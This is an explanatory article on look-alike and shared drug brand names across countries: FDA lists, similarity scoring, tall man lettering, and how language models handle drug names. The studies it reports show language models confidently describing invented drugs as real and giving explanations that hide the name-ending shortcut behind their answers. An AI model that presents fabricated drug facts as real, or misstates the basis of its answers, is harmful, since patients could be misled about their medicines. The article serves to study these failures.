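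Even within these limits, the list seems to have missed at least one name, Naqua, which was trichlormethiazide in the United States and furosemide in Portugal. The FDA credits a *Wall Street Journal* article for that example. Cartia is also missing, perhaps because the aspirin version did not need a prescription. The FDA warned that the list was probably incomplete.

Sharon Treat, who headed a group that favoured importing cheaper drugs, told HealthDay (2006) that the warning was part of a government campaign against imports. The timing may well have suited opponents of imports, but the names are easy to check, and the Serbian and Italian documents confirm two of them. The list could not show how often patients were harmed. ISMP's president, Michael Cohen, told HealthDay that his organisation saw the problem frequently, but the article gives no figures.

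Merchant, Lutter and Chang (2020), in *Identical or similar brand names used in different countries for medications*, repeated the exercise with newer names. They compared the brand names that the FDA approved from 2006 through 2018 with foreign names from WHODrug, a drug dictionary that the Uppsala Monitoring Centre in Sweden maintains. They found 27 American names identical to 38 foreign names for drugs with different ingredients. Another 74 were highly similar to 93 foreign names. They searched for medication errors involving these drugs and found some for only one pair, whose names were similar but not identical.

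The two studies examined different sets of names and used different sources, so the increase from 15 identical American names to 27 does not show a trend. Dilacor, Flomax and Benadryl all predate 2006, so Merchant and colleagues' starting list left them out, and the Dilacor poisoning would not have appeared among the errors they reported. Their method also depends on the WHODrug dictionary, so it would miss a small local brand that the dictionary does not list.

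The near absence of recorded errors is somewhat reassuring, since a frequent and serious problem would probably have produced more records. But people report only a fraction of medication errors, and a mix-up in a foreign pharmacy may never reach an American reporting system. Merchant and colleagues also describe an error that is particularly easy to miss, in which someone has the right drug but consults information about the wrong one. The Cartia team caught their error only because someone checked what the patient was actually taking.

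Both studies started from the names of American products, so they would miss a name that means one drug in Britain and another in Denmark unless an American product also used it. They also did not look for names shared within one country. In India, for example, Medzole is the name of several drugs, ranging from a sedative to a deworming drug, according to Global Health NOW (2024). The number of shared names worldwide is unknown but must be higher than either count.

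### Which meaning would a language model choose?

No published study appears to have tested language models directly on shared brand names. The expectation of errors is therefore an inference from how models learn and from studies of related questions.

A model tends to use the meaning that is most common in its training text, so a user in Belgrade could get the American answer about Dilacor unless something else in the conversation points to Serbia. The most common meaning depends on who has written about the drug, which may have little to do with who is asking. Flathers and colleagues found an American slant in answers about mental health, which suggests that models would usually err towards the American meaning, at least in English.

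Other research supports parts of this argument. *Literature Asymmetry between Efficacy and Limits in Drug Knowledge and Language Models* (2026) compared how plainly Wikipedia, PubMed (a database of medical research) and official drug labels state particular facts about drugs with which of those facts models get right. In some cases the texts named only a broad family of diseases, which led the models to the right family but not the right disease. If the same holds for brand names, a model whose training data mostly describes Dilacor as "a heart drug" could easily pick the wrong heart drug.

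*The Language Blind Spot* (2026) cites earlier findings that models' knowledge of specific things varies by language and is weaker for obscure names. Its own experiment tested three models in twelve languages with questions about 66 brands from eleven European countries. Those were company brands, though, and a company's reputation is much vaguer than a tablet's active ingredient.

The inference may fail for the famous examples, because the FDA's warning and the news stories about it give both meanings of Dilacor and Flomax side by side, and a model trained on them may have learned both. That model might do well on these names and still fail on a pair that nobody has written about. A model can also learn both meanings and fail to use them, as happened in the letter experiment by Chen, Gao and colleagues.

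A model with retrieval could still repeat the pharmacy student's mistake with Cartia, when several sources agreed on the wrong product.

### Why the language of the question is not enough

Many of the clashes between brand names occur between countries that share a language. Benadryl and Sominex contain different drugs in Britain than in the United States. The same is true of Urex in Australia and the United States, and of Rubex in Ireland and the United States. Users in all these countries could write to a chatbot in English, so the language of their question wouldn't show which drug they have. Spanish has the same problem, since a Spanish speaker with a box of Norpramin could have an ulcer drug from Spain or an antidepressant from the United States.

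*Location Not Found* (2026), a study of how models handle questions whose answers depend on place, had to deal with the same problem that a language does not identify a country. Under its translation guidelines, translators must keep such questions ambiguous, so they may not, for example, write "Knesset", which would reveal that the question is about Israel. Where several countries share a language and no dialect has priority, the preferred dialect is that of the most populous relevant country. This rule is sensible for wording a question, but using it to guess where a patient bought a medicine would always favour the most populous country. The guidelines also require answers to list every possibility, which for Benadryl would mean at least three drugs.

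### What the tablet strength can reveal

Better clues are often printed on the pack. *WHODrug*, a paper about the dictionary that Merchant and colleagues used, notes that details such as form, strength and country of sale can help distinguish products with the same trade name. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how much such a detail can matter.

Suppose a user asks about Dilacor without naming a country, and the probability is initially 0.9 that they mean the American product and 0.1 that they mean the Serbian one. The user then mentions that the tablets are 0.25 mg. That is the expected strength for the Serbian product but would be strange for the American one, which is diltiazem. Apotex's *DILT-XR*, the label of an American once-a-day diltiazem product, lists capsules of 120, 180 and 240 mg. Suppose the probability that a user would mention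 0.25 mg is 0.8 if they mean the Serbian product and 0.01, to allow for typing errors, if they mean the American one. All four probabilities are invented for illustration.

| Meaning | Before the clue | Probability of "0.25 mg tablets" | Product of the two | After the clue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| American (diltiazem) | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.009 | 0.10 |
| Serbian (digoxin) | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.080 | 0.90 |

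The last column comes from dividing each product by their sum, 0.089. For the Serbian meaning:

(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.01) = 0.080 / 0.089 ≈ 0.90

The American meaning started out nine times as likely as the Serbian one. The clue, a single detail from the box, is 80 times as likely under the Serbian meaning, so the Serbian meaning ends up almost nine times as likely as the American one.

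The result depends heavily on the starting probabilities. If the model began with 0.99 for the American meaning, because its training text favored that meaning more heavily, the same clue would raise the Serbian meaning only to about 0.45, and diltiazem would remain the better guess. A language model may not do this calculation, but it can make the same kind of mistake by giving too much weight to the common meaning and too little to the drug's strength. The example also ignores the Brazilian and Argentine products called Dilacor.

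A clue can also mislead. The man in the Dilacor case would probably have told a chatbot that he took the tablets for high blood pressure. Suppose he is nine times as likely to say this under the American meaning as under the Serbian one. Combined with the first clue, this makes the two meanings almost exactly equally likely again. But his reason for taking the medicine matched what his doctor had prescribed rather than the tablets he had, which the strength described. Telling the Serbian pharmacist about his blood pressure could have prevented the error, but once he had the wrong tablets, the same information would have made them harder to identify. An answer that settled on diltiazem could have encouraged him to keep taking digoxin, so when the clues conflict, the model has good reason to ask what active ingredient is listed on the box.

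### A prompt written to keep out other drugs' brands

At least one research team has taken shared names into account when building a system on language models. *Knowledge-augmented Agentic AI for Mental Health Medication Information Seeking* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a chatbot that answers questions about the side effects of antidepressants using Reddit posts, patient reviews from WebMD and reports to the FDA. To build a list of drug names for finding relevant posts and reports, the team took 626 generic names from the nervous system branch of a WHO classification of medicines and asked a language model for each one's brand names.

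The prompt specified drugs "intended for nervous system related illnesses". Yu and colleagues say they added this phrase to stop the model from returning identical brand names that belong to other classes of drugs, such as heart medicines. The team used the list throughout the system, so a wrong brand name could pull in posts about an unrelated drug, and the chatbot could then present that drug's side effects as those of an antidepressant.

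Yu and colleagues do not report how many wrong names the phrase kept out, or compare the prompt with a version that lacked it. They report that the best model scored 0.969 out of 1 at extracting medication names from posts, measured against physicians' annotations. A model can score well on this task by recognising that "Norpramin" is a medicine, without identifying whether the person who wrote the post was taking desipramine or omeprazole.

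The phrase also works only when the two drugs belong to different fields of medicine. A similar instruction for heart drugs would not separate the drugs sold as Dilacor, since diltiazem, digoxin, verapamil and barnidipine all treat conditions of the heart or blood pressure. Even across fields, a correct name on the list can still be misread later. Norpramin belongs on a list of antidepressant brands because it is one in the United States. But if someone in Spain, where Norpramin is an ulcer drug, wrote about its side effects in English, a system that relied on the list alone would record them under desipramine. To prevent this, the list would need to include the country of sale next to each name, and the system would need some evidence of where the writer got the tablets.

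## Names that look or sound alike

Two names that are merely similar can still cause a wrong-drug error. Ambien is an American brand of zolpidem, a sleeping medicine. When the FDA compared American and foreign names in 2006, Amyben was a British brand of amiodarone, which treats abnormal heart rhythms. An American who filled an Ambien prescription in Britain could have received amiodarone instead. The names are so easy to confuse that the FDA, in its own warning, spelled the British one "Ambyen" in one sentence and "Amyben" in the next.

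### Counting edits and letter pairs

Edit distance is the smallest number of single-letter insertions, deletions or replacements needed to turn one name into another. Ambien and Amyben have an edit distance of 2, because inserting "y" after the "m" in Ambien and deleting the "i" produces Amyben.

Hadwan, Al-Hagery and colleagues (2021), in *Soft Bigram distance for names matching*, give the standard way to compute it. Let D(i, j) be the distance between the first i letters of one name and the first j letters of the other. Then:

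D(i, j) = the smallest of D(i−1, j) + 1, D(i, j−1) + 1, and D(i−1, j−1) + c

The options correspond to deleting a letter, inserting one, and pairing two letters. c is 0 if the paired letters match and 1 if they differ. The similarity of two names is 1 minus the ratio of the final distance to the length of the longer name. For Ambien and Amyben, it is 1 − 2/6 = 0.67.

Another method counts the pairs of neighbouring letters that two names share. Ambien contains am, mb, bi, ie and en, while Amyben contains am, my, yb, be and en. Each name has five pairs, and they share two, am and en, so the similarity is (2 × 2) / (5 + 5) = 0.40.

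The results differ because a letter in the middle of a name belongs to two pairs of adjacent letters. Ambien and Amyben differ only in their third and fourth letters, which make up a third of each name but affect three of its five pairs.

Unlike those two methods, phonetic coding compares names by sound. It replaces each name with a rough code for its pronunciation. Metaphone, a common version, keeps an opening vowel, drops later vowels and gives the same letter to consonants that sound alike. It turns both Ambien and Amyben into AMBN, so the two names match exactly.

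The table shows the two spelling measures for other pairs. Hadwan and colleagues use Zantac (a stomach medicine) and Xanax (an anxiety medicine) as their example of edit distance.

| Pair | Similarity by edits | Similarity by letter pairs | Same active ingredient? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ambien and Amyben | 0.67 | 0.40 | No |
| Zantac and Xanax | 0.50 | 0.22 | No |
| Dilacor in the United States and in Serbia | 1.00 | 1.00 | No |
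| Advil in the United States and in Canada | 1.00 | 1.00 | Yes |
| Paracetamol and acetaminophen | 0.31 | 0.45 | Yes |

Dilacor and Advil both get a perfect similarity score, although Dilacor is a different drug in each country and Advil is ibuprofen in both. The formulas compare only letters, so they can't show whether a shared brand name contains the same drug in both countries. Checking that requires a drug dictionary that records the country of sale. Measured by letter pairs, paracetamol and acetaminophen, which are the same drug, are slightly more alike than Ambien and Amyben, which are different drugs.

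### How the FDA scores a proposed name

The FDA compares drug names using software called POCA (Phonetic and Orthographic Computer Analysis). It gives each pair of names one score for spelling and one for sound, from 0 to 100, and averages them. In its 2020 guidance, the FDA calls a pair highly similar at 70 or above, moderately similar from 55 to 69, and of low similarity at 54 or below. In the earlier draft, the moderate band began at 50, according to RAPS, a professional society for drug regulation specialists.

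Highly similar names are a serious concern even if the two products come in different strengths, because in the FDA's experience such differences often fail to prevent errors. For moderately similar names, reviewers check whether the names start with the same letter and share at least three consecutive letters. They also check for overlapping strengths or doses, since these usually appear next to the name on a prescription.

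A search for similar names can return far more names than anyone would confuse. For one proposed name, FDA reviewers got 265 results. The agency also tests names on its own health professionals in simulated prescriptions. It treats any error in these small studies as a warning, but does not take the absence of errors as proof that a name is safe.

In the 2020 guidance, the FDA also cites the Dilacor case and advises companies not to propose a name identical or nearly identical to that of a foreign product with a different active ingredient, even if they plan to sell only in the United States. The advice isn't binding, and POCA is little help in following it. FDA's *Phonetic and Orthographic Computer Analysis (POCA) Program* lists four data sources for the software, covering American products, American generic names and the suffixes of biological medicines. None is a list of foreign brands,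 so a company that relied on POCA alone could easily miss a name like Amyben.

### Are the names that people confuse the most similar ones?

In *Linguistic Analysis of Generic-Generic Drug Name Pairs Prone to Wrong-Drug Errors*, Karet (2023) ran POCA on 95 pairs of American generic names. The FDA and ISMP had listed these pairs because of wrong-drug errors and recommended printing parts of the names in capitals. The average score was 69.5, just below the high-similarity threshold of 70. Nearly half the pairs met that threshold, and 94% scored at least 55.

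| Pair | POCA score | Band |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hydroxyprogesterone and medroxyprogesterone | 90 | High |
| Prednisolone and prednisone | 85 | High |
| Morphine and hydromorphone | 56 | Moderate |
| Alprazolam and clonazepam | 50 | Low |
| Metformin and metronidazole | 46 | Low |

The American body that assigns generic names, where Karet works, usually rejects a candidate with a POCA score of 80 or more against an existing name. Almost a fifth of the listed pairs would fail that test. Most of the names are decades old, and all of them predate 2018, when the body began using POCA.

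Fatal mix-ups between morphine and hydromorphone, two strong opioids, continue even though the names' similarity score is low enough that reviewers routinely accept it. That score is an average of 76 for spelling and only 36 for sound. Karet suggests that making the written names easier to tell apart may therefore help more than measures aimed at speech, and that something other than the names may be causing the errors.

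Metformin, a diabetes drug, and metronidazole, an antibiotic, start with the same three letters. Someone who types "met" into a prescribing system may see both in a list and click the wrong one. ISMP and other experts recommend typing at least five letters to avoid this, according to MDedge, a medical news site. Five letters would separate these two drugs, but not hydrochlorothiazide and hydroxyzine, another of the listed pairs, which both begin with "hydro".

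Karet had no comparison group of names that people do not confuse. But for 72% of the individual names, POCA found at least one other marketed name more similar than the listed partner. If similarity alone caused the errors, those closer names should have been on the lists instead. How often doctors prescribe each drug, what it treats and where pharmacies keep it probably matter too. Tests on people may capture more of this than a formula can. Lambert, Schroeder and colleagues (2025) report in *Psycholinguistic tests predict real-world drug name confusion error rates* that experiments on how people process drug names can predict how often people confuse those names in practice.

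### Brand names in Thailand and Iran

Napaporn, Buakaew and colleagues (2022), in *Analogous comparison of registered brand name drugs of tablets and capsules*, examined 15,005 tablets and capsules on Thailand's drug register in 2012. They present the work as a study of look-alike, sound-alike names but counted only identically spelled names, so their results would not include a pair like Ambien and Amyben.

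They found 1,668 brand names with more than one registration. For all but four, every product with the name had the same active ingredient. The four exceptions were:

- Gemzil, which was gemfibrozil (for high blood fats) from one company and captopril (for high blood pressure) from another
- Nizol, which was ketoconazole or clotrimazole, both antifungals
- Myogesic, which was either paracetamol with the muscle relaxant orphenadrine or a different muscle relaxant, tolperisone
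- Ferromin, which was one of two iron salts

Four names is a tiny share, and the two versions of Ferromin are closely related. But even knowing that the user is in Thailand would not be enough to tell which drug Gemzil is.

In *Assessment of Orthographic Similarity of Drugs Names between Iran and Overseas*, Abolhassani, Akbari Sari and colleagues (2017) compared Iranian brand names with drug names used abroad. Iran's trademark office, which is not a health agency, approved the country's drug brands from 2010 to 2014, and the researchers drew 100 of these at random. For each brand, they searched international drug references for a drug with a similar-looking name but a different use, then scored the pair with a model of visual word recognition that gives partial credit for letters that have shifted position. The average match was 77%, and 92 of the 100 pairs scored above the study's threshold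 for high similarity.

The study shows how easy it is to find a foreign look-alike for almost any brand. Letrax, an Iranian brand of the breast cancer drug letrozole, is one letter away from Letrox, a thyroid hormone. But the figures don't mean that 92% of Iranian brands are dangerous, because the researchers chose each foreign partner for its similar appearance, so high scores were almost guaranteed. The 77% is also on a different scale from POCA and can't be compared with Karet's 69.5.

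Abolhassani and colleagues blame the trademark office and want a health authority to approve names. That may be sensible, but they did not run the same search on names a health authority had approved, and those names might have scored similarly. They also did not measure errors, and some of the foreign products may not have been on sale in Iran.

### Do capital letters help?

Tall man lettering, also called mixed-case lettering, capitalizes the parts that differ between similar names, as in predniSONE and prednisoLONE. Hospitals and software companies can adopt it without renaming any drugs.

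Experiments suggest that tall man lettering helps people tell names apart. In *Combination of tall-man lettering and symbol prefixing to improve drug identification*, 26 outpatient pharmacists identified drugs faster and more accurately when the names had tall man letters. ISMP cites numerous studies from 2000 to 2021 in which the lettering, alone or with other changes to the text, improved accuracy or reduced errors. It acknowledges that other studies found conflicting evidence or no benefit, and attributes the disagreement largely to differences in method and weaknesses in the studies.

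Evidence that the capitals prevent errors in everyday care is weaker. In *Does Tall Man lettering prevent drug name confusion errors?*, Lambert (2015) called it incomplete and conflicting and asked for a definitive study. ISMP Canada's *Principles for the Application of TALLman Lettering in Canada* also describes it as mixed. Karet cites a systematic review that found tall man lettering only marginally effective. The reviewers suspected a "quasi-placebo effect", because people benefited more when they knew what the capitals were for. ISMP joined a four-year, FDA-funded project led by Lambert to test whether the capitals reduce errors when staff select a drug.

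Capitalising the letters that differ between two names doesn't help in a spoken order, or when different drugs share a brand name, such as Dilacor.

### What a language model receives instead of letters

A program called a tokenizer cuts text into tokens and replaces each with a number before a language model processes it, so the model does not process a drug name letter by letter. Developers usually build the list of tokens by starting with single characters and repeatedly merging the adjacent pair that occurs most often in a large collection of text. A common word ends up as one token, while a rare brand name may take four or five.

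A small change in spelling can greatly change the tokens a model receives. For example, a tokenizer might split "prednisone" into "pred", "nis" and "one", but "predniSONE" into "pred", "ni", "SON" and "E", because most tokenizers treat capital and lowercase letters as different characters. (These splits are invented, and real ones vary between models.) The capitals, called tall man letters, help pharmacists tell similar names apart, but they could produce a sequence that is less common in a model's training data. A model can still learn that both sequences refer to the same drug if each appears often enough during training, and the same is true of common misspellings. No published test appears to have measured how tall man letters affect a model's answers.

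*Detecting Misspelled Drug Names Using Transformer-Based Language Models*, from September 2026, is the most relevant recent test. It used two spelling classifiers, one that worked with pieces of words, as chatbots do, and one that built each word from its characters. For training, the researchers took names from RxNorm and created errors by inserting, deleting, replacing or swapping letters, or by substituting a neighbouring key. They tested the classifiers on nursing home records, which contained real errors such as "Zorfan" for Zofran.

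The character-based classifier caught 78% of the misspellings among nursing home names that had not appeared in training, and the other classifier caught 71%. Overall, the two were almost equally good at telling correct spellings from wrong ones, so working with characters brought only a modest gain.

False alarms were a bigger problem than missed errors. An ordinary spellchecker caught nearly every error but also flagged about 70% of correct names that were new to it. The classifier based on word pieces flagged about 28%. Every method tested got the same 100 names wrong, and 99 of these were correct names flagged as misspellings, mostly brands such as Veozah. Foreign brands are likely to cause the same problem, since a model trained mainly on American names could flag correctly spelled foreign ones as errors.

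The researchers also tested an August 2024 version of GPT-4o. It did worse than both classifiers on 2,000 names from RxNorm but outperformed them on most measures for 200 names from the nursing homes. Newer models may well do better. The test measured only whether a model could detect misspelled names, so a model could pass without identifying which drug the writer meant.

### When the mistake is also a real name

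If a user types "Amyben" instead of "Ambien", a model may give a good answer about the wrong drug, because Amyben is also a drug name and its spelling doesn't suggest an error. A name like "Zorfan" does suggest an error, because no drug is called that.

Software that tolerates misspellings can also mistake one drug for another. *Combining string and phonetic similarity matching to identify misspelt names of drugs* found 1,442 misspelt forms of 409 drug names in Portuguese-language medical records, including 52 forms of propranolol. For propranolol, allowing one edit scored 0.31 and allowing two scored 0.82, where 1 means finding every misspelling with no false matches. But a search that allows two edits also treats Amyben as a misspelling of Ambien.

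Filtering possible misspellings by sound can still confuse two drugs. *Automatic Identification of Individual Drugs in Death Certificates* describes a program that generates every variant one edit away from a drug name and keeps those with the same Metaphone code, which represents how a word sounds. "Prosac" passes this filter as a misspelling of Prozac, an antidepressant. "Prazac" would also pass, but the FDA's 2006 comparison lists it as a Danish brand of prazosin, a drug for high blood pressure. The program also filters ambiguous words, but that filter could catch Prazac only if its word lists included Danish brands.

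A drug name can also change when a patient says it to a voice assistant. Many voice assistants convert speech into text and then pass the text to a language model. The speech recogniser chooses words based on both their sound and how common they are, so a British patient who says "Amyben" could easily get "Ambien" in the transcript. The language model then receives a familiar drug name with nothing to show that it was misheard.

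Reading a photographed prescription carries a similar risk. The FDA received reports of pharmacies dispensing iodine instead of Lodine, an anti-inflammatory. The two names differ only in the first letter, and a handwritten "L" can resemble an "i". In another case, a 50-year-old woman was hospitalised after taking Flomax, the prostate drug, instead of Volmax, which eases breathing. Some newer models process sound and images directly, but they can also mistake one name for another. Speech and handwriting systems may have been tested on drug names, but no test seems to measure how a confused name affects a chatbot's advice.

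A wrong name can go unnoticed even if the user's country is known. Accupril is an American brand of the blood pressure drug quinapril. Dropping one "c" and changing the "u" to "e" gives Acepril, which in the FDA's comparison was lisinopril in Denmark, enalapril in Hungary and Switzerland, and captopril in Britain. An American visiting Copenhagen who typed "Acepril" by mistake could get an answer about lisinopril. All four drugs treat high blood pressure, so saying what the tablets are for would not reveal the error.

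## Guessing what a drug is from its name

Acepril has been a brand name for three different drugs, but their generic names (lisinopril, enalapril and captopril) all end in "-pril", the stem for ACE inhibitors, a class of blood pressure medicines. A pharmacist who had never come across one of the three could still work out from its generic name roughly what it does, and expect the dry cough typical of the class.

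### When stems help and when they mislead

Someone who is allergic to penicillin can spot the danger in the name amoxicillin, but not in Augmentin, the brand name of a product that contains it. Language models can also benefit from stems such as "-cillin". This ending often appears in text about bacterial infections, so a model can learn to link it with antibiotics and write something sensible about a penicillin that rarely appeared in its training data.

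But a stem identifies only the class. Patients usually take lisinopril once a day and captopril two or three times, and the names don't show this. Readers can also easily look at too little of the ending. Omeprazole, fluconazole, albendazole and metronidazole all end in "-azole", but they treat stomach acid, fungal infections, worms and bacterial infections. Their stems are longer: "-prazole", "-conazole", "-bendazole" and "-nidazole". Even those can mislead, since aripiprazole, which also ends in "-prazole", is an antipsychotic.

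Brand names are even less reliable. Norpramin looks as if it contains "-pramine", the stem for a group of antidepressants. The American product called Norpramin is one of these, but the Spanish one is an ulcer drug.

### Ampicillin, dimicillin and dimiglimto

*What's in a Name? Morphological Shortcuts by LLMs in Pharmacology* (Mo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested how far language models rely on these endings. The researchers took 653 real drugs, nearly all the examples in the American Medical Association's list of stems, and invented two names for each. For ampicillin, they invented "dimicillin", which has a nonsense opening and a real ending, and "dimiglimto", which is all nonsense. They searched Google to make sure that no invented name with a real ending belonged to an actual medicine.

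Their vocabulary differs from the WHO's. They call "-cillin" an affix and use "stem" for the other part, "ampi-". Below, "ending" refers to parts like "-cillin" and "opening" to parts like "ampi-", except in the names of the scores.

The ten models were Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5-mini, Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen2.5 7B, two versions of OLMo 3 7B, and three models with extra medical training (MedGemma 1.5 4B, HuatuoGPT-o1 7B and Meditron3 7B). Each model did two tasks:

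- In the multiple-choice task, the question was "What is dimicillin?" The options were the definition that fits the ending, the definitions of two unrelated drugs, and "non-existent drug".
- In the open-ended task, the model answered a patient's question, such as whether dimicillin is effective for a bacterial infection. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then judged whether the reply treated the drug as real. It agreed with human annotators in 92% of 300 cases.

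Giving an invented name a real ending was enough to make models produce facts about the drug class. Models chose the matching definition, or discussed the invented drug as a real medicine, more often for names like dimicillin, which has a real ending, than for names like dimiglimto, which does not. In the multiple-choice task, the effect was stronger in larger models, including Llama 3.1 70B and the two Gemini models. In the open-ended task, Meditron3 and HuatuoGPT were the most likely to accept invented drugs as real, and they often treated real, half-invented and nonsense names the same way.

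Both tasks push the model towards accepting the name. A model that picks the penicillin definition for dimicillin might only be choosing the best option available. The open-ended question has a false premise, as did the letter requests that Chen and colleagues used, because it assumes that the drug exists. Mo and colleagues partly answer this objection with a third test, in which they asked only "What is dimicillin?" with no options and no mention of an illness. Models still tended to describe a medicine, including for names made from everyday words, such as "tablecillin".

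Telling the models to think through the evidence first made them more cautious about invented names, but also slightly more likely to reject real drugs.

Replies that treated a half-invented name as real seldom expressed any uncertainty about it. The share that did was 1.8% for Gemini 3 Flash, 27% for OLMo and 34% for Meditron3.

It is less clear how many endings reliably have this effect. The researchers tried each ending with ten openings on OLMo and Qwen. The paper's main text describes few endings as stable, but its appendix describes stable effects as widespread. In both, the strongest cases include the highly informative endings used for cancer drugs that block one specific protein.

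### Scoring the parts of a name

A correct answer about ampicillin could come from what a model has learned about ampicillin, or just from the ending "-cillin". To separate the two, Mo and colleagues also combined each real opening with a nonsense ending, which gives four versions of every name. They compared the probability the model assigned to the right answer for each version. The probabilities below are invented to show the arithmetic.

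| Name | Opening | Ending | Probability of the right answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ampicillin | Real | Real | 0.9 |
| Dimicillin | Nonsense | Real | 0.7 |
| Ampiglimto | Real | Nonsense | 0.2 |
| Dimiglimto | Nonsense | Nonsense | 0.1 |

The real name raises the probability by 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 over complete nonsense. The three scores divide up this gain:

- Affix score (ending alone): (0.7 − 0.1) / 0.8 = 0.75
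- Stem score (opening alone): (0.2 − 0.1) / 0.8 = 0.125
- Holistic score (the extra gain when both parts are right): (0.9 − 0.7 − 0.2 + 0.1) / 0.8 = 0.125

The scores always add up to 1. Here three quarters of the gain comes from the name's ending, so most of the apparent knowledge of ampicillin is general knowledge about penicillins.

For each drug, the researchers averaged the scores over ten sets of nonsense parts. They assigned the drug to the highest-scoring category if its score led the next by at least 0.1, and otherwise called it mixed. If the real name did not reliably raise the probability by more than 0.1, they recorded no signal, meaning the model handled the real drug much like a nonsense word.

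The calculation requires the model's internal probabilities, which many commercial developers do not release, so the researchers did the full analysis on only three small open models. The table shows how many of the 653 drugs fell into each category.

| Model and task | Ending | Whole name | Opening or mixed | No signal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OLMo, multiple choice | 120 | 115 | 34 | 384 |
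| OLMo, open-ended | 80 | 172 | 67 | 334 |
| Qwen, multiple choice | 206 | 157 | 40 | 250 |
| Qwen, open-ended | 110 | 187 | 98 | 258 |
| Meditron3, multiple choice | 204 | 152 | 55 | 242 |
| Meditron3, open-ended | 39 | 97 | 43 | 474 |

In the multiple-choice task, the answer depended mainly on the name's ending for 18% of drugs in OLMo, 32% in Qwen and 31% in Meditron3. Excluding drugs with no signal, the share was 45 to 51%, compared with 22 to 28% in the open-ended task. This difference makes sense because an ending is enough to pick a drug's class from a list but much less useful for deciding whether the drug suits a particular illness.

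Relying on the ending made little difference to accuracy in the multiple-choice task. Qwen chose the right definition for 80% of the drugs in its ending group and 79% of those in its whole-name group. In the open-ended task, OLMo treated 59% of the drugs in the ending group as real medicines, compared with 70% in the whole-name group.

The open-ended scores estimate whether a model treats a drug as real from the probability that it answers "Yes" when asked whether the drug works for an illness. This is a weakness, because a model could recognise a drug and still answer "No" if it rates the treatment as poor.

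### Explanations that leave out the ending

Asking a model for its reasons may not reveal that it guessed from a drug's name. Mo and colleagues asked three models to explain their answers for 70 drugs where the answer depended on the name's ending. The models chose the right definition for 51 to 65 of the real names, but none mentioned the ending more than three times.

With the invented names, where the ending was the only clue, Meditron3 chose the matching definition 42 times and mentioned the ending twice. Qwen chose it 41 times and mentioned the ending eight times. OLMo mentioned the ending more often, in 12 of its 26 matching choices. The other two models' explanations would usually have looked like ordinary knowledge about a drug that doesn't exist.

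The researchers also looked for the shortcut inside the models. They ran one prompt with a name like dimicillin and another with a name like dimiglimto, copied some internal values from the first run into the second, and measured how the answer changed. In OLMo and Qwen, copying values from the last piece of the drug name in the early and middle layers had a strong effect on the answer.

They then found an adjustment to one of these layers in OLMo that could strengthen or weaken the shortcut. Weakening it changed the answer to "non-existent drug" for 84% of the invented names that the model had strongly matched to a class. This adjustment might one day help developers make models more cautious, but the researchers tested it only on invented names, so nobody knows how many real drugs the adjusted model would also reject.

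### Rare drugs and borrowed facts

OLMo's developers publish its training data, so Mo and colleagues could count how often each drug name appears there. Of the 653 names, 37 never appear and 28 appear at least a million times.

In the multiple-choice task, answers about rarer drugs depended somewhat more on the ending of the name. The rank correlation between a drug's frequency and its affix score was −0.21, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means no relation. Common drugs had slightly higher holistic scores, with a correlation of 0.17. Both correlations are weak, and the one with the affix score disappeared in the open-ended task. The analysis left out drugs with no signal, which were more than half the total in both tasks and may include many of the rarest.

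The order in which the model learns may explain this. In versions of OLMo saved at different stages of training, the link between endings and classes appeared earlier than knowledge tied to whole names. If a drug seldom appears in the data, the model may never learn more about it than its ending suggests. The way the tokenizer split the names had no significant relation to the affix score in any of the three models.

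A model that relies on the ending of a drug's name can attribute one drug's properties to another. The ending "-azoline" covers both antihistamines, such as antazoline, and drugs that narrow blood vessels, such as naphazoline. When the researchers asked OLMo whether antazoline works for allergic conjunctivitis (itchy, red eyes caused by an allergy), it described antazoline as a drug that narrows blood vessels and does not treat the allergy itself. It recommended antihistamines instead, although antazoline is one.

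Antazoline's affix score in this task was 2.27 and its holistic score was −1.52. An affix score above 1 means that the ending "-azoline" raised the probability OLMo assigned more when it followed a nonsense opening than when it was part of the drug's actual name.

OLMo made a similar mistake with seliciclib, an experimental cancer drug. It attributed to seliciclib the targets and successful breast cancer trials of other drugs ending in "-ciclib". It did not attribute properties of related drugs to minocycline or zolpidem, which had high holistic scores. These four drugs are the paper's illustrations, so they do not show how often such mix-ups happen.

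Models also described invented drugs using information about real ones. Two annotators checked the claims in 70 replies that treated a fictitious drug as real, and found that 79% of the replies contained information that belonged to a real drug. The model had often presented the invented name as another name, or a brand name, for that drug.

### Pokémon in the medication list

A model may also accept a name that has no drug ending. *Drug or Pokémon?* (Henry, Smith and colleagues, 2026) examined whether language models can recognise fabricated medications, using names from the Japanese monster franchise Pokémon. Mo and colleagues cite the study as evidence that models have mistaken such names in medication lists for real drugs.

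The mistake probably comes from the list, because in the text that models learn from, an unfamiliar word between two medicines is nearly always a third medicine. Stems are unlikely to explain it, since nobody coined Pokémon names to signal a drug class. A list would have the same effect when a patient types out everything they take and includes a misspelled or foreign name among familiar ones.

Models probably differ a great deal in how easily they are fooled by invented names. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* gave 57 models 200 invented names of microbes in the proper two-word Latin form. The prompt told the models they could answer that a species was unknown, but they assigned properties to the invented species in about a third of all replies. The rate ranged from 0.5% for GPT-5-nano to 92% for Llama 3.2 3B. The test covered microbes rather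 than medicines, but the results suggest that a model can learn to reject a well-formed name it has never seen.

### Snow, bile and tea leaves

Many Chinese medicines have names containing ordinary words that may or may not refer to an ingredient. New Snow Tablets (Xin Xue Pian), for example, contain no snow. *Do "New Snow Tablets" Contain Snow?* (Li, Cai and colleagues, April 2025) tested eight models, five of them specialised in traditional Chinese medicine, on 220 formulations drawn at random from China's official pharmacopoeia.

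The researchers first asked each model to list the ingredients of every product. All the models got most of the lists wrong. One common error was taking the name literally. For Saiga Horn Capsules, the specialised model BianCang correctly listed saiga horn but left out nine other ingredients, including honeysuckle and mint oil.

Models also guessed common herbs. Liquorice is in 55 of the 220 formulations, but one version of BianCang listed it for 153. HuatuoGPT2, another specialised model, named ten ingredients for Xinnaojian Tablets, which are made only from tea leaves. When the researchers asked whether tea was the only ingredient, the model answered no and repeated its list.

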